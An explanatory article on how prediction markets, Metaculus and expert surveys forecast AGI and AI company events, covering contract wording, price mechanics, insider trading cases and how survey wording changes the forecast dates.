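Kalshi's version is titled *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, but its rule also requires only that OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". The crypto wallet company Solflare, which offers Kalshi's contracts to its users, listed it at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

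A broader Kalshi contract covers every company. Around June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The company has to claim AGI explicitly, so "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. A private company is eligible if at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or business, so a start-up seeking publicity could settle the contract on its own. A laboratory could also build AGI and never use the word. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, for example, have at times given it commercial reasons to time such a declaration carefully.

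A 71% probability before 2030 is consistent with a Metaculus median of November 2030, because someone could sensibly believe both that a company will probably claim AGI by 2029 and that no system will have passed the four tests by then.

The prices for different years look odd next to each other, though. They imply a 29% chance that no company will announce AGI before 2030. If none does, the chance of an announcement during 2030 is only 2 in 29, or 7%. The same calculation for 2029 gives 7 in 36, or 19%. Some decline makes sense, because years without an announcement would suggest that companies had dropped the term. Traders may also see little point in correcting a price that is a few cents off when the contract takes more than four years to pay.

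The range is wider still on Manifold. Traders in the copy of the Metaculus question had an expected year of 2036, and The Information reported even odds of arrival before or after 2036. Early in 2025, traders in another Manifold market, on AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 47%. The expected year in the copied question doesn't necessarily contradict Metaculus, because it is an average, and late dates pull an average up much more than a median. For example, with a 70% chance of arrival in 2030 and a 30% chance in 2050, the median is 2030 and the average is 2036.

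### Why the price is not a probability

Suppose a contract on AGI has four years to run and everyone knows that AGI won't arrive in that time. A No share is then certain to pay $1, but a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay at most 1/1.04⁴ of a dollar for it, or about 85 cents. A Yes share and a No share together always pay $1, so a No price of 85 cents corresponds to a Yes price of 15 cents. If Yes trades at 10 cents, No costs 90 cents, and the trader earns more by investing elsewhere. The Yes price can therefore stay anywhere up to about 15 cents, even though AGI has no chance of arriving before the contract ends.

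The same reasoning works for any probability. Let p be the true chance and d today's value of a dollar guaranteed at settlement, here 0.855. Buying Yes is worthwhile only below p × d, and buying No only when Yes is above 1 − (1 − p) × d. Between these two prices, nobody gains from trading. If the true chance is 20%, Yes can sit anywhere from 17 to 32 cents. The band is always 1 − d wide, or about 15 cents here.

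Interest on open positions narrows the band. Kalshi began to pay it in 2024, at a variable rate that started near 4%. Polymarket followed in 2025 with 4% a year, but only on a short list of long-running markets. If the platform pays the same 4% that a trader could get elsewhere, the band disappears, and at 3% it shrinks to about 4 cents. But a trader whose alternative is a share portfolio with an expected return of 8% still faces a band of about 14 cents on a platform that pays 4%. On Manifold, the drawback of a long market is that the play money in it can't be used for other bets.

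The delay before payout accounts for little of the price of a short contract. The Polymarket contract at 12% in June 2026 had 211 days left. At 4% annual interest, a certain dollar at the end of that period was worth nearly 98 cents, so the delay could account for only about 2 cents of the price. A trader who was sure that OpenAI would make no announcement could have bought No at 88 cents and earned 13.6% in seven months. Traders didn't push the price down to 2 cents, either because they saw a real chance of an announcement or because they didn't think the profit was worth the trouble. The second is quite plausible in a market with so little trading. Ten thousand No shares would have made a profit of $1,200, and an order of that size might have moved the price before it was filled.

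The low value of winnings in a world transformed by AGI has the opposite effect and lowers the price of Yes. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 40% chance and values a dollar after AGI half as much as a dollar without it. If she buys a Yes share at price y, she gains 1 − y if AGI arrives, which she counts at half, and loses y if it doesn't. She breaks even when 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − y) = 0.6 × y, which gives y = 25 cents. A market of traders like her would show 25% even though they all believed the chance was 40%.

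The size of this effect depends on the contract's wording. A company could announce AGI years before anything changes for most people, so the winnings would still be worth about as much as usual. The discount is probably small for contracts on an announcement and would be largest for a contract on transformative AI itself. Because the time value of money can keep the Yes price too high while this effect pushes it too low, no standard correction can turn the price of a long-term contract into a probability.

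### Who decides

Traders also have to forecast how the judges will rule. Some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that AGI is already here. Whether such a remark counts depends on the contract, on whether the remark is official, and on whether the executive claims AGI for the company or for the industry in general. The broad Kalshi contract requires an official announcement that the company itself has achieved AGI. Polymarket's 2025 contract accepted a statement from an official representative of OpenAI and also relied on "a consensus of credible reporting".

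On Polymarket, approved users propose the outcome, and if someone disputes it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. The voters may have money in the contract. ClearMarket gives the 2026 contract a grade of C for its sources, because the contract relies on several and has no rule for when they disagree. This uncertainty affects the price. If there is a 10% chance of a clear announcement and a 6% chance of an ambiguous remark that the voters would accept half the time, a Yes share is worth 13 cents.

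Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money, but they may wait years and get no score. Administrators can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the rules turn out to be defective, and in either case nobody's forecast counts. The AGI question could easily run into either problem, because it depends on a model car from 2021 and two exams for AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, complains that both prediction markets and Metaculus constantly try to cheat their readers by "gaming resolution criteria".

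### How far to trust these crowds

Traders lose money when they are wrong, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes a scoring system designed to reward people for stating what they believe. The forecasts can change on any day, while most surveys take a year or more to repeat. Past forecasts also stay public, so anyone can see that the crowd's date for AGI was once 2047.

Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who choose to forecast AGI probably find it more plausible than most, which may skew the forecast. A market should in principle correct this, because sceptics can profit by betting against enthusiasts. But with only $78,000 of trading and several years to wait for a payout, sceptics have little to gain by taking part.

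Metaculus doesn't give forecasters more weight for being more confident. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objected that "you can't size your bets", so someone who knows nothing has as much influence as an expert. But this also means a rich trader with a mistaken opinion can't move the forecast date. Metaculus forecasts were on average more accurate than Manifold's prices on questions that both sites asked, so the lack of betting doesn't seem to have hurt accuracy much.

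Copying is harder to assess. Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens so that the earliest answers don't influence the rest, but everyone who has joined this question since 2020 could see the median first. If ninety of a hundred forecasters copy the other ten, the crowd knows only as much as those ten. The copies would also be recent, so they would get extra weight, hold the median in place and make the crowd look more united than it is. But the middle half of the latest distribution still covers more than eight years, so at least some forecasters aren't copying the median.

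The most serious objection is that nobody has yet gained or lost a point for their AGI date. Metaculus users do have records on shorter-term AI questions, but those records are poor. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported a Brier score of 0.237 for community forecasts on AI questions, not far below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, against 0.126 for all topics. About 37% of the AI questions had resolved Yes, and forecasting 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd. Forecasts made a year before resolution scored 0.254, although only 13 questions had been open long enough to count. These are small samples from early 2023, and a crowd can be bad at yes/no questions about next year's AI systems and still be roughly right about a date in the 2030s. Still, the crowd's record gives little reason to trust its AGI date.

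Grilo also applied Augenblick and Rabin's test to 199 AI questions. In the second half of the time each question was open, movement in the forecasts was about 50% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Grilo didn't find this statistically significant, but the analysis averaged the significance levels of individual questions instead of pooling the data. The forecast on a single question almost never moves enough to fail the test, so the result doesn't rule out overreaction by the crowd.

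Until November 2024, Metaculus also produced the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and, as Metaculus explains, pushed the result further from the middle to correct for common biases. On AI questions it scored 0.168, well ahead of the ordinary community forecast. Automated forecasters now match the best people on standard forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Metaculus leaves bots out of the community forecast by default.

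## Short-term markets on AI companies: leaks, rumours and insiders

Contracts on AI companies' launch dates or valuations settle within weeks or months, so traders soon learn whether they were right. These contracts attract little of the money in prediction markets. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, monthly trading volume had passed $20 billion by January 2026, up from $1.2 billion in early 2025. By early November, a Polymarket contract on Anthropic's stock market debut, one of the year's biggest financial events, had attracted about $319,000. In markets that small, a few well-informed or well-funded people can move the price.

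### The week of GPT-5's launch

In the summer of 2025, Polymarket had a contract on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Björkegren notes that the market began to rise on 3 August, four days before the launch, and gives this as an example of how prediction markets can reveal leaks.

Someone may well have leaked the date. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales later flagged some trades on GPT-5's release date as suspected insider trades. But the price for one week can also rise because an earlier week has ended without a launch. Suppose traders think a launch is equally likely in each of the next four weeks, and each week trades at 25 cents. If the first week passes without a launch, the other three should rise to 33 cents, even though nobody has learned anything from inside the company. 3 August was a Sunday,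 so the end of a week may explain part of the rise.

Traders would have learned little about GPT-5 even from a genuine leak of its launch date. Björkegren points out that information about how much better the model would be had been coming out gradually for months. A trader who knew the launch date could still have no better idea than anyone else of when AGI will arrive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

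In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported the reaction in two markets. One was a perpetual future on the trading site Ventuals, a contract with no fixed end date whose price tracks Anthropic's expected valuation until the company goes public. It fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and was back at $550 billion within a day or two. The other was a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026, which fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%.

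The size of the first fall depended on how traders read the order. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from much of the computing power it rents from Amazon and Microsoft, which both have military contracts. Anthropic replied that the designation covered only the use of its models on Pentagon contracts. Astral Codex Ten estimated that, on this narrower reading, about 10% of Anthropic's business was at risk. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court, so the expected loss would have been about 3% of the company's value. That is $15 billion, or a fifth of the actual fall.

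Traders must therefore have put some weight on the literal reading at first. The two prices at the low point give a rough idea of the loss they feared. If traders saw a 76% chance that the company would pass $500 billion, and expected it to be worth $550 billion in that case, an average of $475 billion implies a value of about $240 billion in the other 24% of cases. That would be a severe loss, though not an absurd guess for an AI company that had lost its main suppliers. The calculation is loose because the contracts covered different dates and a few hasty sellers may have pushed the futures price too low.

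Most of the fall reversed within days, as traders learned more, including Anthropic's account of what the order meant and the reasons to expect that its big investors would lobby for the narrow reading. Both the fall and the recovery could therefore have been reasonable responses to the information available at the time, rather than an overreaction and its correction. It also made sense for the Polymarket price not to recover fully. If the average forecast was back at $550 billion but traders were less sure of it, the chance of ending below $500 billion would still be higher than before.

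Traders may have judged the effect of one news item about right while badly underestimating Anthropic's growth. A private funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, well above the $500 billion mark, and by November it was worth about three times the $550 billion to which the futures contract had recovered.

### Anthropic's valuation at its debut

On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put 65.5% on a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion and 18% on one between $1.75 and $2.00 trillion. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Information was unusually plentiful by then, since Anthropic had published its prospectus and third-quarter results and the sale was about two weeks away.

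The shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% above the $83 offer price, giving the company a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is almost exactly the boundary between the two leading brackets. With about 18 billion shares, each cent on the share price changed the valuation by $180 million, so the winning bracket depended on the exact closing price and on which shares counted under the contract's rules. The offer price would have valued the company at about $1.50 trillion, at the other edge of the favourite bracket.

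This makes the contract a poor way to grade its traders. Their 65.5% forecast for the favourite has a Brier score of 0.12 if that bracket won and 0.43 if it narrowly lost, although the valuation was practically the same in both cases. A fairer test is to weight the midpoint of each bracket by its price, which gives an expected valuation of about $1.69 trillion, only 3% or 4% below the first day's close.

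The 65.5% was the midpoint between two prices. A Yes share in the favourite bracket cost 68.3 cents to buy, and a No share cost 37.3 cents, which is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Someone who thought the true chance was 64% or 67% had no profitable trade, so news that changed beliefs by only a few points could leave the price unchanged.

The gap on each side of the midpoint was about 4% of the price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket contracts and found that this gap was typically about 2% for those near even odds. It was three to four times wider, relative to price, on contracts that cost less than 10 cents, so the price of an unlikely event is especially imprecise. For heavily traded American shares, the gap is below 0.1%. Trading volume can also mislead, because some people trade with themselves. Such trades made up 22%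 of the volume on one of the 600 contracts, although the median was 1%.

### Suspected insiders

The best-documented suspected insider is Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". Prosecutors charged him in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he used a confidential internal tool to bet on markets about Google. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025 and profited by about $1.2 million.

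Most of the known bets were on who would top Google's search rankings for 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Spagnuolo first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets after internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Gizmodo reports that the same account also won more than $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention that bet.

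No court has ruled on whether Spagnuolo broke the law. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, and he says he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). In October a judge in the same district refused to dismiss similar charges against a soldier accused of betting on a secret operation in Venezuela. The judge held that the commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information (The Legal 500, *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed*, 2026). Whether these contracts count as "swaps", a type of derivative that the law regulates, will depend on the evidence at trial.

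OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but has not named the person or described the trades. Unusual Whales used signs such as account age and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes one cluster, in which 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. These signs are grounds for suspicion, but a lucky gambler with a new account would show them too.

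A much larger study has the same weakness. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, searched more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts and flagged 210,718 cases in which one account's bets on one contract looked informed. These bets won 69.9% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million more than expected. But profitability was one of the five signals used to flag the cases, so part of the high win rate comes from the selection. The excess profit averages less than $700 per case, which suggests that dramatic wins like AlphaRaccoon's are rare.

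### Do insiders make prices better?

Economists have long defended informed trading because it moves prices towards the truth. Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, told Fortune (2026) that insider trading is "rampant" on ordinary stock markets as well. By his account, half of the price change from a big company announcement happens before the news is public, with insiders causing half of that early movement and traders who notice them and join in causing the rest.

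The opposing argument starts with the market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and 10% of orders come from insiders who know the outcome, while everyone else buys or sells at random. If the event is coming, 55 of every 100 orders will be to buy, 10 from insiders and 45 from others. If it isn't coming, only the 45 from others will be to buy. A buy order therefore raises the estimated chance of the event to 55%, and a market maker who sells a Yes share for less than 55 cents will lose money on average. For the same reason, she will pay no more than 45 cents for one.

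An outsider who puts the chance at 53% now has no reason to trade, so the price never reflects her research. If only 2% of orders came from insiders, the market maker could sell at 51 cents and buy at 49. Trading would be cheaper for everyone except insiders, and the outsider would take part, but the price would approach the truth more slowly. Raising it from 50% to 90% would take 55 more buys than sells, compared with 11 when insiders place 10% of orders.

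Real insiders may contribute less to accuracy than this example suggests, because they profit most by buying before the price has moved. Mitts and Ofir describe an account that first bet on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke. The market price still implied a 17% chance, so anyone relying on it an hour before the news would have thought a strike unlikely. Copycats can then move the price further than the insider did. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that two copycats staked $200,000 and $100,000 after spotting one suspicious bet on Iran.

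The available data on accuracy favour the sceptics. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports larger forecasting errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning buying or selling so one-sided that some traders probably know more than the rest. This doesn't prove that insiders make prices less accurate, because surprising events both produce large errors and make inside knowledge most valuable.

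To keep the benefit of informed trading, Macey and Enriques (2026) would let people trade on lawfully obtained information and punish those who breach a duty of confidence. Cornerstone Research's *Regulation of Trading in Prediction Markets* uses a trader known as Theo, who made more than $80 million on the 2024 election, as its example of legitimate research. Macey and Enriques would also have exchanges refuse contracts on narrow outcomes that a participant can control. French authorities are investigating whether someone won weather bets by using a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026). An employee who can delay a model's release by a day could similarly decide a bet on the release date.

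The case for tolerating insider trading looks weak in markets on launch dates. The public learns of a launch only a few hours or days before the company announces it, while outsiders pay higher trading costs throughout. The case would be stronger for a contract on whether AI will be doing most of a laboratory's research a year from now, because laboratories have the best evidence on that question and outsiders might otherwise wait a long time to see it.

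### How one order moves a thin market

Suppose the best offer to buy a Yes share is 48 cents, and sellers are offering 300 shares at 52 cents, 400 at 55 and 500 at 60. Someone who urgently wants 1,000 shares buys everything at the first two prices and 300 shares at the third, for $556. The last trade was at 60 cents, so a website that shows the latest price would put the chance at 60%, up from about 50%. One that shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell would put it at 54%. Readers can't tell from either figure whether she had inside information, wanted to create a headline or typed the wrong number.

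Manifold sets prices by formula, so the cost of distorting one is easy to calculate. An automated market maker holds a reserve of Yes and No shares, and the Yes price is the number of No shares divided by the total. When someone buys Yes, the market maker converts the money into equal numbers of Yes and No shares and adds them to the reserve. It then gives the buyer Yes shares until the product of the two share counts returns to its previous value.

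If a market holds 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares in reserve, the price starts at 50%. A buyer who spends 105.5 units receives 201 Yes shares and raises the price to 55%. If the true chance is still 50%, her shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so she can expect to lose about 5 units. Another trader who pushes the price back to 50% can expect to gain the same 5 units. On Manifold, 100 units were worth a dollar in donations to charity in early 2024, so the reward for correcting this error would have been only about five cents.

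Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such errors last. In 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. After a week, the ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets had shrunk only to about 7.3 points, and part of it was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

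The distortions faded faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus. An outside estimate gives traders a reason to doubt the price, when they might otherwise assume that whoever moved it knew something. In the study's simulations, the distortion lasted longer the further traders moved their own beliefs towards the market price.

These markets were small, and the experiment left out any in which moving the price by five points would have cost more than $2. An older study of racetrack betting found that the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter also cancelled his bets before the race. Prices probably recover faster on large Polymarket contracts than on Manifold. But Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would resolve after 2025, because few other platforms run markets that long.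 They note that very long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, which is a concern for AGI contracts that run for years.

Traders can also try to change the evidence used to settle a bet. In March 2026, bettors pressed a reporter at The Times of Israel to change his account of a missile strike, and one who had staked $900,000 threatened his life, according to The Nation. AI contracts that are settled using news reports of company announcements could give traders the same incentive to pressure reporters.

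### The Q* rumour

A rumour about a secret breakthrough is harder to trade on than a launch date, because it may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters then reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some staff believed that a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI, partly because it could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren.

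Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received one. Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggested the project existed but did not show how important it was.

The project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September the company released o1, the reasoning model the press had been calling Strawberry. Models of this kind later made large gains in mathematics and programming. The rumour was right about a promising line of research, but nothing that followed supported the talk of an immediate threat to humanity.

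AGI forecasts show no lasting response to the rumour. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI was eleven months later at about the end of 2024 than it had been in July 2023, a period that included both the rumour and the release of o1. These two readings are too far apart to rule out a brief jump in November 2023. A muted reaction would have been reasonable at the time, since employees at ambitious laboratories get excited whether or not they have made a breakthrough.

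Altman's job was much easier to bet on than Q* because the contract had a clear answer within days. VCPost reports that a newly created account made more than $16,000 by betting on his return and then became inactive. Someone who correctly believed in Q* would have had to wait ten months for o1, and even its release left it unclear whether AGI was any closer.

### Automated traders

Software already does much of the trading in some of these markets, but its speed does little to keep prices accurate when correcting an error earns only a few cents. Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots built to exploit pricing errors made a large share of Manifold's trades, yet most of each artificial price change survived the first week.

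Some bots probably make distortions worse. In August 2026, Landymore quoted comments describing bots and large traders copying suspicious bets on Polymarket. A bot that copies a real insider spreads accurate information faster, but it will copy a manipulator just as readily. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, none of the distortion went away when every trader adopted the market price as her own belief.

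AI systems that calculate their own probabilities could have the opposite effect by giving traders an independent figure to compare with the price, much as a Metaculus forecast does. The best of them already match top human forecasters on standard questions. But in the Anthropic market in November, trading on the favourite bracket would have been worthwhile after costs only if such a system's estimate was below 62.7% or above 68.3%. An employee with a new account may also know that the company has just moved a launch to Thursday, which a system limited to public sources would miss.

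## Expert surveys: how the wording changes the date

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports very different dates depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Most respondents were asked about tasks, and together they gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group, asked about occupations, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply within 122 years.

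The forecast date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks, when it should have been about the same or earlier. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, cover the 2022 and 2023 editions. The results of the 2024 edition came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, summarises them. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in all four:

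| Asked in | Replies (response rate) | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| Mid-2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) doesn't belong in this series because it used a different definition. Zhang and colleagues asked most respondents about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much easier standard than every task.

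### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Before answering the occupation question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People who got the task question weren't asked about particular jobs first. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so only the occupation group could allow for wars or other disasters.

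Respondents may also have taken adoption into account, even though both definitions included an instruction to consider only feasibility. The word "occupation" brings employers, licences and trade unions to mind, and these may have influenced their answers.

The researchers' forecasts for their own job are especially hard to reconcile with the task date. In 2016, the median forecast for a machine that could replace an AI researcher was 80 years away among people who had studied in Europe and 124 years away among those who had studied in North America. "Every task" includes AI research, yet the group asked about tasks expected machines to do all of them within 45 years.

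A third approach gave a date close to the one for tasks. In 2023, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the 19 years is for a typical area, while the date for every task depends on the slowest one.

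The earlier date is also cited more often. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations (2116).

### A year or a probability

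In a second experiment within the surveys, half of the respondents receive a probability and supply a year ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half receive a year and supply a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled timeline would give matching answers to both questions, because the answers are points on the same curve.

The two wordings produce answers that differ by a factor of two. In 2023, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task gave a median of 20 years. Among those asked for the probability by a given year, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After fitting and pooling all the answers, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the first group and 34 from the second. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a difference in the same direction.

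Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the researchers average the two. One possible reason for the difference is that asking for the year of a 90% chance assumes that such a year exists. A respondent who is given a year and asked for a probability can answer zero. More than half of those asked how likely it was that machines could do every occupation within ten years answered 0%.

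The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more general explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*. People without a settled opinion make one up on the spot, so small cues in the question have large effects. He compares the survey with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" do so. Most AI researchers seem to lack a settled opinion about when machines will become smarter than people, since only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought about it extensively. They are experts at building AI systems, which has little to do with answering a question about 2060.

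Wording has had an even larger effect on the general public's answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to human survival differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

### From three numbers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average the curves' probabilities for each year, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. The 2047 date comes from this average, so very few respondents may have named it themselves if asked for a date.

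Averaging the years directly would not work because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the median answer for the number of years until there is an even chance that every occupation could be automated was 70, but the mean was about 784,000.

Averaging researchers' probabilities produces a flatter curve than taking the median, with more weight on very early and very late dates. Suppose three researchers put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%. The average is 35%, although two of the three think it very unlikely, while the median is 10%. For distant years, when most people are close to certain, a few firm sceptics pull the average below the median. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he checked.

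The fitted curves can also misstate what people said. The surveys use a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Such errors matter little once the answers are combined, since Adamczewski got nearly the same pooled result with curves that match all three points exactly.

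The larger choice is whether to combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally, took medians, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can thus yield a median of 2047 from the tasks question, 2116 from the occupations question, or 2073 from both. Respondents differ even more widely than these medians, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

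### What the surveys can show about change

If a wording adds twenty years to every answer in each survey, the forecast year means little, but the change between surveys can still be informative. Between mid-2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Even people given the wording that produces later dates predicted a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined result from both wordings in 2022.

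A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain the fall. AI Impacts invited authors from six publications in 2023, up from two, but those from the original two had very similar views to the rest.

The respondents changed their near-term forecasts much less. Both surveys asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The forecast dates for these moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If respondents had only concluded that AI was progressing faster than they had thought, all the waits should have shrunk by a similar proportion. The wait until AI can do every task, counted from 2022, fell by about a third, so a milestone six years away should have moved about two years closer. The date for every task therefore moved roughly twice as much as the near-term changes would suggest. Some researchers may have started to expect progress to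 accelerate later, which would fit this pattern. Others may have responded to a year of excited news by changing the answer they had thought about least.

The 2024 edition moved the task date another five years earlier and the occupation date another 18. But the answers were 21 months old when it was published. Portfolio also reports that the authors think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences used to compile the invitation list.

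A recent poll suggests how much depends on the definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Some of the contrast with 2042 must come from almost two years of progress, and the sample is small. Still, a researcher could easily say that AGI in this sense is already here and that machines able to do every task are decades away.

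### A panel that answers repeatedly

The AI Impacts surveys mostly reach new people each time. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, instead surveys the same people about once a month. Its more than 300 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. About a quarter of the industry group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions.

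These experts disagree widely. In 2025, the most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%. Across all questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to uncertainty within each expert's forecast.

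Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on AGI. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The baseline is human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

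Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave a year for this, assuming it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The assumption makes the date look earlier than it is. An expert whose answers match both medians gives an 80% chance that it happens at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Her overall probability for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The panel's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that year at about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but the later date is the better one to use when comparing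 LEAP with an ordinary median, like the one on Metaculus.

Under the voting rule, experts have to forecast both when a qualifying system will arrive and when the panel will agree that it has. An expert who expects the system in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will take three years to agree should answer 2048. If she thinks they are easily impressed, she should answer earlier than 2045. A delay seems more likely, since someone would have to compare the system with top professionals in every desk job. The 80% also includes doubt about the vote. It could come from a 90% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and an 89% chance that a majority then recognises it. The Institute has planned survey waves only through 2028, so the panel may no longer exist when a system qualifies.

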